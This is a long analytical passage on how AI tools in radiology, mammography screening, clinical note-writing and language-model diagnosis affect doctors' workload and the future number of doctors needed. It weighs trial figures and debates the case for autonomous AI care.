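His evidence for growth is that the number of cross-sectional scans, mainly CT and MRI, nearly doubled over the past decade. Doubling in ten years means growing 7.2% a year, or 41% in five years. That is less than 49%, and imaging as a whole has grown more slowly than CT and MRI. The table shows how many radiologists would be needed after five years of growth at that pace and at 4% a year, the rate at which American imaging grew in the 2000s.

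| Cut in radiologist hours per scan | Growth needed to break even | Growth needed per year | Radiologists needed if volume grows 41% | If volume grows 22% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14% | 16% | 3.1% | 22% more | 5% more |
| 33% | 49% | 8.3% | 5% fewer | 18% fewer |
| 49% | 96% | 14.4% | 28% fewer | 38% fewer |

If radiologists' workload grows 41%, the need for radiologists rises only if AI saves less than 29% of their time. Langlotz's central estimate therefore does not support his claim that the need will keep growing, only more slowly. The claim would follow if departments adopted the tools slowly or rejected delegation, and he thinks both are quite possible.

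Radiologists' work would also shift from X-rays towards CT, which the average doesn't show. On his assumptions, each CT scan takes 26% less time to interpret, so 41% growth in CT volume would leave radiologists with slightly more CT work than before. X-ray volume would have to more than double to make up for a 55% cut in time per scan, and nobody expects that much growth.

Langlotz's narrower claim about jobs is easier to defend. He writes that most areas are short of radiologists and that their number is fairly static, so a 5% fall in need could shrink the shortage without any radiologist losing a job.

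### Mammograms and the second reader

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, so they can drop one reading and still have a radiologist look at every woman's images. Researchers tested this in Sweden's MASAI trial, randomly assigning 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI between April 2021 and December 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk examinations, and two read the high-risk ones, which made up 7.2% of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists displayed at the end of their reading.

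The two groups were almost the same size, about 53,000 women each:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The number of recalls rose by 8%, a difference small enough to be chance.

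A screening programme that uses AI to reduce reading must also show that it does not miss more cancers. The usual measure is the interval cancer rate, which counts cancers diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of that range is below 1.20, the limit the researchers had set in advance, so the trial showed that the rate was not much worse with AI. The 12% drop in interval cancers that Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* highlights, from 93 to 82, could easily be chance. The gain in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is better supported, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

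Hernström and colleagues counted the readings saved but not the time. An average reading takes about 59 seconds, according to the study of AI as an additional reader, so the 48,444 readings saved come to roughly 800 hours for 53,000 women screened. That is less than half a year's work for one full-time doctor. If each of the 83 extra recalls took a radiologist an hour, they would use up about a tenth of the time saved. The percentage saving is large, but it frees few doctors because a mammogram takes so little time to read.

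The saving also does not carry over to countries such as the United States, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. With AI, the Swedish radiologists in MASAI did 1.15 readings per woman, which is more than American radiologists do now. Halving the reading in America, as Langlotz assumes, would require software to clear mammograms that no doctor sees, which was not tried in MASAI. In South Korea, which also uses single reading, AI support raised cancer detection by 13.8%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, but there was no second reading to drop.

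### Arbitration in the British studies

British researchers, many of whom worked for Google, tested a different arrangement in which Google's software replaced the second reader. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took the old mammograms of 50,000 women from two London screening centres and kept the first reader's original decision. Where the centre's rules called for arbitration, in which a pair of readers settles the case, 22 readers did it afresh. Sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% with two human readers. Both numbers look low because the researchers counted every cancer that appeared in the following 39 months, including many that nobody could have seen at the time.

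The software replaced half of the readings on the images it could process. It could not process 8.7% of cases, such as those of women with breast implants, so the overall saving was 46%. But the software and the first reader disagreed more often than two human readers do, and arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, they rose by 142%.

Arbitration is slow. Warren and colleagues assumed that one arbitration takes five times as much reader time as an ordinary reading, and estimated that total reading time fell by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other. Applying the same factor of five to their published counts gives a smaller saving, about 34%. That is close to the 32.1% in a companion study of 115,973 women at five screening services, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of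 AI for breast cancer screening*, where the arithmetic is easy to follow:

- With two human readers: 249,916 readings + 5 × 7,740 arbitrations = 288,616 reading-equivalents
- With AI as the second reader: 133,943 readings + 5 × 12,408 arbitrations = 195,983 reading-equivalents

The 46% cut in readings therefore reduced the time doctors spent by about a third. Each woman whose second reading goes to software saves one reading, but each extra arbitration takes as long as five, so the saving would disappear if the software sent an extra 20% of women to arbitration.

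Kelly and colleagues also ran the software silently on live cases in London, with no effect on patients. At first it flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set its threshold using mammograms from 2016, and the newer images were different enough that the threshold no longer worked well. After they reset it, the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. A service that uses such software will need someone to watch for this problem, and Langlotz left that work out of his model.

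Human arbitrators also reduced the benefit by overruling the software in 93 cases where it had correctly recalled a woman with cancer. Doctors did not find most of these cancers until later. The software had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers could check the location, so the arbitrators had some reason to doubt it.

After Denmark's breast screening programme adopted AI for routine use, reader workload fell by 33.5% while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Based on the Swedish, British and Danish results, a fair estimate is that AI saves a third to just under a half of the reading work where two people used to read every mammogram.

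### Chest scans in Beijing

The evidence for other scans is thinner and less encouraging. In *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, Liu, Wu and colleagues studied 185,044 CT reports from two Beijing hospitals that installed software to find lung nodules, one in January 2019 and the other in June 2021. They measured the time between a junior radiologist opening the images and submitting the report. They compared how this time changed after installation for chest scans and for scans of other parts of the body, which the software did not read. The same 74 radiologists wrote reports before and after, so staff turnover could not explain the results.

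At Beijing Anzhen Hospital, AI software saved 1.37 minutes per report relative to the other scans. The saving grew over time, and by the second year chest reports took about 28% less time than before. At Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, reports took 0.90 minutes longer, though this could be due to chance. The two hospitals used similar software in almost the same way. Anzhen's radiologists were more senior, but seniority did not affect how much time the software saved. Anzhen had used its software for longer, so Changgung might have saved time later too.

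Liu and colleagues also give a combined result, an increase of 0.86 minutes per report, but it is probably misleading. One hospital saved 1.37 minutes per report and the other lost 0.90, and they had about equal numbers of reports, so the average should be a small saving. The discrepancy probably arises because 79% of the chest reports came from Changgung before the software was introduced, while 75% came from Anzhen afterwards. The researchers adjusted for differences between the hospitals, but the combined figure still seems to reflect this change in mix as well as the effect of the software.

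Even Anzhen's time saving applies to only part of the work. Liu and colleagues analysed only the time junior radiologists spent drafting reports, although a senior radiologist reviewed every report before it went out. The software also detected only lung nodules, while the radiologist had to examine the heart, bones and everything else in the scan.

### Blood clots in an American hospital system

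*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, at a large American hospital system from 2012 to 2024. Between August 2019 and July 2022, the system installed software at eight sites to flag clots. The average radiologist went from reading 5.3 of these scans a month to 10.4, while the total number of scans rose by 16%. These figures alone don't show that radiologists read each scan faster. Patients were no more likely to die within a year.

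Radiologists' productivity doubled after the AI rollout, but the study can't show how much of the increase AI caused, because it compares averages before and after and includes no hospital that went without the software. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that the doubling may reflect changes in who was reading the scans, or long-run trends in volume and staffing. The earlier data cover 309 radiologists, and the later data only 187. The share of scans from emergency departments also rose from 56% to 75%, so the work may have moved to a smaller group who cover emergencies.

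The 16% figure is misleading too, because the period before the software lasted about 7.4 years and the period after it lasted at most 5.2. Annual scan volume rose by about 65%, but it had already been rising steeply for years before the software arrived, so much of the rise in scans per radiologist may be a continuation of that trend.

The researchers measured speed as the time from a doctor ordering the scan to the radiologist giving a diagnosis, which went from 3.57 hours to 3.72. That time also includes waiting for the scanner and in the queue, so it could stay flat even if radiologists were reading faster or slower.

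The software is unlikely to have saved much time. It was meant to alert radiologists to urgent scans, but the typical radiologist had already opened the case when 99.7% of alerts arrived. Radiologists who looked at the software's image preview finished their reports a median of 1.4 minutes sooner than those who did not. Ten scans a month is also a tiny part of a radiologist's job, so even halving the time each one took would have freed well under a few hours a month. The researchers plan to estimate the effect properly by using the staggered rollout to compare sites that had the software with sites still waiting for it.

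AI tends to save more time in controlled experiments than in hospitals. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance cut reading time by 27%, and a study of a working hospital that found reporting was no faster nine months after the hospital installed similar software. Radiologists in an experiment are usually not interrupted by phone calls, and they know they are being timed.

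Some radiologists may save no time with AI. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) describes an experiment in which 140 radiologists read chest X-rays. Some did meaningfully worse with AI than without it, and their years of experience did not predict which ones. The experiment measured accuracy, not time, but a radiologist who cannot tell when to trust the software will probably also be slow to check its results.

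Most of the programs in these studies are several years old. Sweden's trial used software from 2021, and Anzhen's dates from 2019. Both do narrow jobs, while today's general-purpose models can do more, especially by drafting the whole report. The published savings are therefore a weak guide to how much time newer tools could save. As long as a radiologist has to sign each report, though, the time needed to check the tools' output will still limit the gain.

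### AI scribes

Notes matter more than scans for the total number of doctors needed, because nearly every doctor writes notes. An AI scribe can save at most the time spent typing. Unlike image-reading software, it has little effect on the diagnosis or the length of the conversation, and the doctor still has to correct and sign its draft.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use one of two commercial scribes or neither for two months. Doctors using Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing each note than the control group. For those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot, the difference was 1.7%, which was indistinguishable from zero. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so Nabla may have saved nearer 30% in the visits where they used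 it. Doctors also reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant errors, so they still have to check them.

The effect on h is small. If a doctor spends five minutes writing the note for a half-hour visit, a 9.5% saving in writing time is about 28 seconds, or 1.6% of the visit. A 1.6% increase in the number of visits would use up the time saved.

Doctors seem to value the scribes for reasons other than saving time. In the Los Angeles trial, survey scores for burnout and workload improved modestly with either scribe, including the one that saved no measurable time. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being* (Afshar and colleagues, 2025) reports on 66 clinicians who started using a scribe at randomly chosen times over 24 weeks. Their scores for exhaustion and disengagement fell clearly, but their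 professional fulfilment rose too little to rule out chance. If less exhausted doctors retire later or work longer hours, scribes could increase the supply of doctors by more than the time savings alone would, but trials lasting a few months are too short to show that.

Neither trial was designed to test whether doctors then see more patients. The best evidence comes from a larger, non-randomised study, Rotenstein and colleagues (2026), *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity With Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Powered Scribes*. At five American academic medical centres, clinicians who adopted AI scribes spent about 16 minutes less on notes for every eight hours of scheduled patient time than colleagues who did not, and had about half a visit more per week. A doctor with three eight-hour days of appointments a week would save about 48 minutes and use perhaps 15 of them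 for the extra half-visit. The rest would presumably go to finishing earlier, other paperwork or longer conversations. Clinicians who choose to adopt a scribe may differ from those who don't, so these modest differences could overstate or understate the scribes' effect.

Clinic managers could change this by filling the freed minutes with appointments, as some clinicians interviewed about scribes said their employers had done. But 16 minutes is about 3% of an eight-hour day. If every doctor in a country saved that much time and spent it all on patients, the effect would be like adding three or four doctors for every hundred.

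## Language models in diagnosis and treatment decisions

Unlike an AI scribe, a large language model can conduct part of the consultation itself. It can question the patient, list possible diagnoses, choose tests to tell them apart, propose a treatment and adjust it over months as results come in. These steps take up much of a doctor's working day in family medicine and other specialties with few procedures. A language model could therefore save far more doctor time per case than a scribe, which saves half a minute on a half-hour visit.

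*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes AMIE, a research system that Google built on its Gemini models. AMIE keeps a running file on each patient, with a summary, a list of possible diagnoses, the facts still missing and a draft plan. It updates the file during the conversation and chooses each question to fill in what is missing. If a patient reports a cough, for example, it might ask about fever, then smoking, then any new medicine. Before giving an assessment, it reads its summary back to the patient for corrections. It then presents possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with a doctor.

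### Written cases and patient actors

Most comparisons of doctors and language models use written cases. Researchers give the same case to both, and other doctors mark the answers. Many of the cases are diagnostic puzzles from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are hard.

Early models were no better than doctors. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which models such as GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were right 52.1% of the time, while expert doctors scored 15.8% higher. Later models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do much better. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave 143 journal cases to OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. Its list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3% of cases, and it chose the right next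 test in 87.5% of the cases where a test made sense.

The same team tested o1-preview on five cases about treatment and next steps, where it scored a median of 89%. Doctors had scored 34% on those cases in an earlier trial. An online letter to the journal, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, objects that this 55-point gap is not clear evidence that the model is better than doctors. On another test, o1-preview was not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous diagnoses that nobody should miss.

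Real patients arrive without their test results. To imitate this, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 of the journal's cases into exercises in which a doctor or a model starts with two or three sentences about the patient and then asks questions or orders tests. Another language model has the full case file and gives only the information that each question or test would uncover. If the published case doesn't mention a test, this second model generates a plausible result. Each test has a price, and each round of questions counts as a $300 visit.

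Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator has one model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful tests and one checks the panel's work. Running on o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, it diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, compared with 20% for British and American doctors with a median of 12 years' experience. According to Medical Economics, the doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or internet access. They were also generalists who would normally have sent many of these patients to a specialist, so the 20% is a poor guide to doctors' accuracy in ordinary care.

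The costs matter more for the number of doctors, because tests create work. On its own, o3 got 78.6% of cases right but spent $7,850 per case, while the doctors spent $2,963. The orchestrator, which includes a panel member that vetoes poor-value tests, spent $2,397. A model's spending depends heavily on its instructions, which may explain why Xi found language models more expensive than doctors while other researchers praise their low costs. A hospital that earns money from scans might write different instructions than an insurer would.

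Conversations with patient actors come closer to a real visit. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* summarises a trial by Tu and colleagues in which an early version of the chatbot AMIE, running on Google's 2023 model PaLM 2, put the right diagnosis first in 78% of 159 acted consultations, compared with 66% for twenty primary care doctors. Medical Economics reports that doctors who judged the consultations rated AMIE's history-taking favourably in 85% of cases and the human doctors' in 50%. However, all the consultations were typed, which is normal for a chatbot but unusual for a doctor.

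### Real patients

Brodeur and colleagues also tested the full version of o1 on the records of 76 randomly selected patients in the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and two senior doctors read the same text at three points and listed the likely diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows the share of patients for whom each list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

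| Moment | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right for 51 patients and the better doctor was right for 42. By admission, the gap had shrunk to two patients. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, an earlier draft of the study). The model is now two years old, and newer ones probably do better.

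The two doctors never met the patients, and neither they nor o1 made a decision that affected anyone. Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, stresses this in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. The doctors and o1 were asked for a second opinion, whereas emergency doctors mostly have to decide who is in danger, where each patient should go and what to do immediately. A second opinion might prevent a mistake, but the emergency doctor still has to do every task as before and also read the opinion.

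Between April and November 2025, 100 people with urgent care appointments at a Boston primary care clinic described their symptoms to Google's AMIE in a text chat up to five days before the visit. The first 50 or so used a version running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest used one on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues checked the charts of the 98 who kept their appointments. AMIE had put the final diagnosis first in 56% of cases and somewhere in its list of up to seven in 90%. Doctors who compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians' own, without knowing which was which, rated them about equally good overall but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

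The fall from 78% with actors to 56% with patients does not prove that AMIE did worse than a doctor would have, because the researchers did not score the clinicians against the final diagnosis. The 90% figure is also less certain than it looks, because no test confirmed the diagnosis for 52 patients. Their final diagnosis was a clinician's judgment, and that clinician often had AMIE's list before the visit. The patients were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients and needed good English and a computer to take part.

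An internal medicine doctor watched each of these chats with AMIE live, ready to stop it, so the study used more doctor time than ordinary care. None of the doctors had to stop a chat, although one corrected AMIE's mistake about the date of an operation. Routine use would remove this supervision, but the study had no comparison group, so it is unknown whether visits would also be shorter. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, clinicians said they had no chance to read AMIE's notes before the visit.

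In *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, Shahriar reviews a test of software from the company K Health on 461 real online urgent care visits, mostly for coughs, urinary symptoms and similar complaints. The software questioned patients for about five minutes before they saw a doctor. Reviewers judged its advice optimal or reasonable in 86% of cases and the doctors' in 79%, but they knew which advice came from the software, and eight of the study's authors worked for K Health. The software also gave no advice in 21% of the visits with complete records, because its confidence was too low. If a service delegated visits to software, doctors would still see those patients, and their visits would probably take longer than average.

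A reader's comment beneath an essay by the oncologist Prasad makes the broader objection that in every study where a model beat doctors, a human expert had first collected and checked the facts of the case. It cites Hager and colleagues, who found that models did much worse on 2,400 real patients when they had to gather the information themselves. Those models are old now. In a 2026 study by Ferber and colleagues, GPT-4o and o1-preview worked through emergency patients' electronic records and chose their own tests. They diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases correctly, against 78.1% for ten doctors. But the simulated patients' answers came from discharge summaries, which doctors write when they already know what was wrong.

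The start of a visit, when the patient has a vague complaint and no test results, is still the hardest part for the models. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested 21 models on whole cases and found that they were good at naming the final diagnosis but poor at early, open-ended reasoning, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026). In the emergency department results, the o1 model was also least accurate at triage, but so were both doctors, who scored about 12 and 17 points below the model at that stage.

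Patients can also leave out what a model needs to know. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) tested 1,298 members of the public, some with help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, on ten medical scenarios. According to the comment on Prasad's essay, the problems arose in the exchange of information between person and model. If so, a clinic that delegated history-taking to a model might still need someone to help patients through it, though not necessarily a doctor.

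### Treatment and long-term illness

Treatment decisions are harder to grade than diagnoses, because two good doctors may treat the same patient differently. So researchers often check how well a plan follows clinical guidelines, the published rules for treating each disease.

*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test. Trained actors played patients in 100 scenarios, each with three visits, and exchanged typed messages with both AMIE and one of 21 primary care doctors. Between visits, the patient's symptoms, test results and response to treatment changed. This version of AMIE used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model. One of its two parts talked to the patient while the other searched 627 British guideline documents and wrote a plan. The doctors could consult the same documents.

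Specialists judged AMIE's plan appropriate after the first visit in 88% of scenarios and the doctors' in 74%. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* gives the figures in the version *Nature* published in 2026 as 95% and 72%. At the second and third visits the difference was small enough to be due to chance. AMIE's treatments matched the guidelines more often at all three visits (93% against 81% at the last), and its instructions were more precise. But the team had built the scenarios from those same guidelines, so the test favoured whoever looked things up most thoroughly. In practice, a doctor may also have only ten minutes and a patient who cannot afford the recommended drug.

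The team also used American and British drug references to write 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines. Even on the easier questions, AMIE got only 73.8% right and the doctors 67.4% when they could consult the references. A tool that gets about a quarter of such questions wrong needs its answers checked, although a pharmacist or a second program could do that.

A treatment plan for diabetes or heart failure may need revising for decades, so a model that manages the illness has to change its conclusions when the facts change. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports that models do this unreliably. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* adds that a model with near-perfect scores on medical knowledge may still do badly on tests of this skill. It also cites a study that tested 31 models on 100 real consultations in which primary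 care doctors had asked specialists for advice. The worst model made recommendations that could cause severe harm in 22.2% of cases.

### Treatment matched to one patient

Guidelines set rules for groups, such as everyone over a certain age with high blood pressure. Personalised treatment adjusts the drug or the dose to one person's genes, history and test results. In cancer care, a laboratory may read the genes of a tumour, and the oncologist then looks for a drug that targets one of its mutations. Genes also affect doses. Some people inherit a weak form of the enzyme that breaks down a common chemotherapy drug, and the usual dose can kill them.

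Personalised care takes time without AI. If six specialists meet and spend ten minutes discussing each patient's tumour, each case takes one doctor-hour. Software that searched the research, summarised the patient's record and halved the discussion would cut this to 30 minutes of doctors' time. The specialists would then spend more time in total only if the hospital sent them more than twice as many patients. That is possible, because many patients with cancer never have their case discussed in such a meeting and drug companies keep adding targeted drugs. Whether personalised care needs more doctors therefore depends on how many patients go without it now.

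Software can also add work by finding options that nobody would have looked for. *The Daily Dose* (2026) describes a language model in radiation oncology that summarises patients' records and identifies clinical trials they might join. Someone then has to explain the trial, check that the patient qualifies and carry out the extra visits.

Dosing is a better candidate for saving doctors' time. In a 2023 trial that Medical Economics describes, a voice assistant adjusted insulin for people with type 2 diabetes, and they reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted it. A doctor usually changes the dose at an appointment or after a call, while software can do it whenever a new blood sugar reading arrives. The trial was tiny, with "sixteen patients per arm" according to the comment on Prasad's essay. If the clinic would otherwise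 have made four ten-minute calls, the software saves 40 minutes per patient. If the patient would have waited for the next appointment, it saves no time, though the patient gets better care.

Some tools change which kind of doctor a hospital needs. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports that language model support raised the share of correct stroke treatment decisions from 60.0% to 84.6% among doctors who were not stroke specialists, and from 66.7% to 83.3% among junior specialists. The gains among expert specialists could have been due to chance. A hospital with such a tool might not need a stroke specialist on every night shift, but it would still need another doctor at the bedside.

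### Emanuel and Khosla's case for AI alone

The *JAMA* essay of August 2026 goes much further than these results. Its authors are Ezekiel Emanuel, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former White House health adviser, his colleague Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Khosla's son Neal. The opening, reproduced in Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, lists five tasks at which language models already rival or beat doctors: drawing out information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. It then argues that where AI alone is consistently better than a doctor alone, it is also better than the two together, so a doctor who checks AI's work will tend to make care worse. The authors expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical workflows,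 "maybe many," by 2030.

The claim about teams is the essay's most important one for the number of doctors, since hospitals mostly plan to keep a doctor checking. Simple arithmetic shows how it could be true. Let p be the share of cases that AI gets right, c the chance that the doctor corrects a wrong answer, and d the chance that the doctor overrules a right one. Then

team accuracy = p + (1 − p) × c − p × d

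A doctor who corrects half of an AI's wrong answers and spoils a tenth of its right ones raises accuracy from 60% to 74% if the AI is right 60% of the time, but lowers it from 90% to 86% if the AI is right 90% of the time. The doctor's check improves accuracy only if the ratio of these two rates, wrong answers corrected to right answers spoiled, is greater than the ratio of the AI's right answers to its wrong ones. At 90% accuracy, the doctor has to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, and at 99%, more than 99 times. Arbitrators in the British breast screening research spoiled right answers when they overruled the software on cancers it had correctly flagged.

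The essay supports the claim with a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, as Medical Economics reports. Adding a person improved results where people were better than AI and worsened them where AI was better. In a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. The essay attributes this to two habits. People tend to override a computer's advice even when they know it is more accurate, and experts do this most. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose their skill, which would lower c.

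*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that, in the same meta-analysis, human-AI teams trailed the better partner by only 0.23 standard deviations, and people with AI beat people without it in 85% of the studies. A health service choosing between doctors with AI and doctors without it should choose doctors with AI. Emanuel and his co-authors want it to consider a third option.

Two of the four authors stand to gain if health services take that option. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an online primary care company that his son runs. In a later essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, he discloses a stake in a start-up co-founded by his son where doctors supervise AI assistants. The *JAMA* essay expects AI alone to overtake that arrangement. Prasad sees nothing unusual in these interests, since many doctors who write in *JAMA* profit from the drugs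 and devices they recommend, and he finds the *JAMA* essay's thesis plausible. The studies behind that thesis deserve the same scrutiny, because Google's staff helped test AMIE, Microsoft's tested the orchestrator and K Health's tested their own product.

### The replies

The American Medical Association rejects the conclusion. John Whyte, its chief executive, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Chest pain is an easier case for his side than a blood pressure check would be, because the patient may need a procedure within the hour and, even according to the essay, robots cannot yet do procedures on their own.

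Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in his book *A Giant Leap* that doctors aided by AI will be the top tier of care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class." The essay quotes this view to disagree with it. According to KevinMD (2026), Wachter also thinks the doctor-patient bond may be easier to replace than doctors believe. He wants medicine to extend its trust in AI step by step, as Waymo did with driverless cars.

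In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji says that hospitals have spent decades measuring whether doctors follow recommended steps, and have learned that better scores do not reliably mean healthier patients. He thinks the AI studies repeat the mistake of judging care by the steps. He points to a trial in Kenyan clinics where AI improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. Studies measure steps partly for a practical reason. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that researchers can easily trace a choice of test to the model, but many other things affect whether a patient dies.

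The evidence from real care is thin. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) cites a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and only 19 were prospective randomised trials. *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol calls the essay's claim "unproven" for this reason. Emanuel agrees that few of the studies took place in real clinics, and says the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment holds such tests back.

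### Trials of doctors working with AI

Four randomised trials have compared doctors alone, doctors with AI and AI alone on written cases. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors up to six diagnostic cases, with or without GPT-4. A follow-up, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 doctors five cases about treatment. McDuff and colleagues tested 20 doctors and a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 302 journal cases. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors the six cases from the first trial and a GPT-4 instructed to act as a colleague. The model worked out its own answer, compared it with the doctor's, listed the disagreements and criticised both answers.

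| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, PaLM 2 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 as colleague | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |

The last row is the best evidence against Emanuel and Khosla, but it only partly rebuts them. Changing how GPT-4 presented its advice raised the doctors' gain from two points to between seven and ten, so the presentation partly explains the small gain in the first trial. But the doctors still scored slightly below GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues call that difference insignificant, though a trial of this size could easily miss a gap of a few points. After doctors saw the AI's advice, 8% of their answers on diagnosis and next steps got worse, while 36% improved.

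No trial in the table shows a team of doctor and AI clearly outperforming AI alone, as Wachter's top tier would require. Trials that use written cases are unlikely to show this, because the doctor and the model have the same information about the patient. In a clinic, the doctor can press on the abdomen, notice that the patient is frightened, or remember that the same patient never took the last prescription. Each of these raises c, the chance of catching an error. The clinicians' more practical plans in the AMIE study are weak evidence of this.

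The AI did not save the doctors much time. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors in the first trial spent 519 seconds on each case with GPT-4 and 565 without it, a difference that could be chance. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors took 631 seconds per case when the AI gave its view first and 688 when they answered first. The trials differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but on the same six cases the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial, who gained most from AI, spent 12% to 22% longer than the first trial's doctors did without it. If the same thing happened in clinics, better care from AI-aided doctors would require more doctors for the same number of patients.

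### What AI-only care would do to the number of doctors

If Emanuel and Khosla are right about accuracy, and health systems act on it, doctors would save time on visits that AI handles without them. Suppose AI takes one visit in ten and a tenth of those patients still see a doctor. Doctors then have 9% fewer visits. AI would probably get the simple ones, and if those take half as long as the rest, doctors save only 4.7% of their time. Across all specialties, that would be slightly more than the estimated American shortfall of 4.2%. If AI took half of all visits under the same assumptions, doctors would save 30% of their time, and the number of visits would have to grow by 43% to keep as many doctors busy.

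Surgeons, obstetricians and others who work with their hands would lose few jobs, while family doctors, endocrinologists and general physicians would lose the most. Patients' need for sympathy might not protect those jobs. Prasad guesses that an oncologist spends about 5% of the week in long talks about the end of life, and doubts that an oncologist has to do the consoling. He reads the essay as suggesting that AI and a kind local nurse could be better than a trip to a famous clinic.

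Wachter's two tiers could lead to the same cut in the need for doctors, or to none. If the patients in economy class see a doctor today, the need falls. If they now see nobody, doctors lose no work, and some gain it when the software refers patients to them.

Accuracy scores are not enough to predict how many doctors will be needed. A model could outperform every doctor in the country on written cases without changing that number if hospitals still assigned a doctor to every case. If insurers accepted a model's answers for sore throats, even a mediocre one could reduce the number. The studies also don't measure how a model's answers affect the number of later visits. A correct diagnosis on the first day could spare a patient years of repeat appointments and tests, or it could lead to years of treatment.

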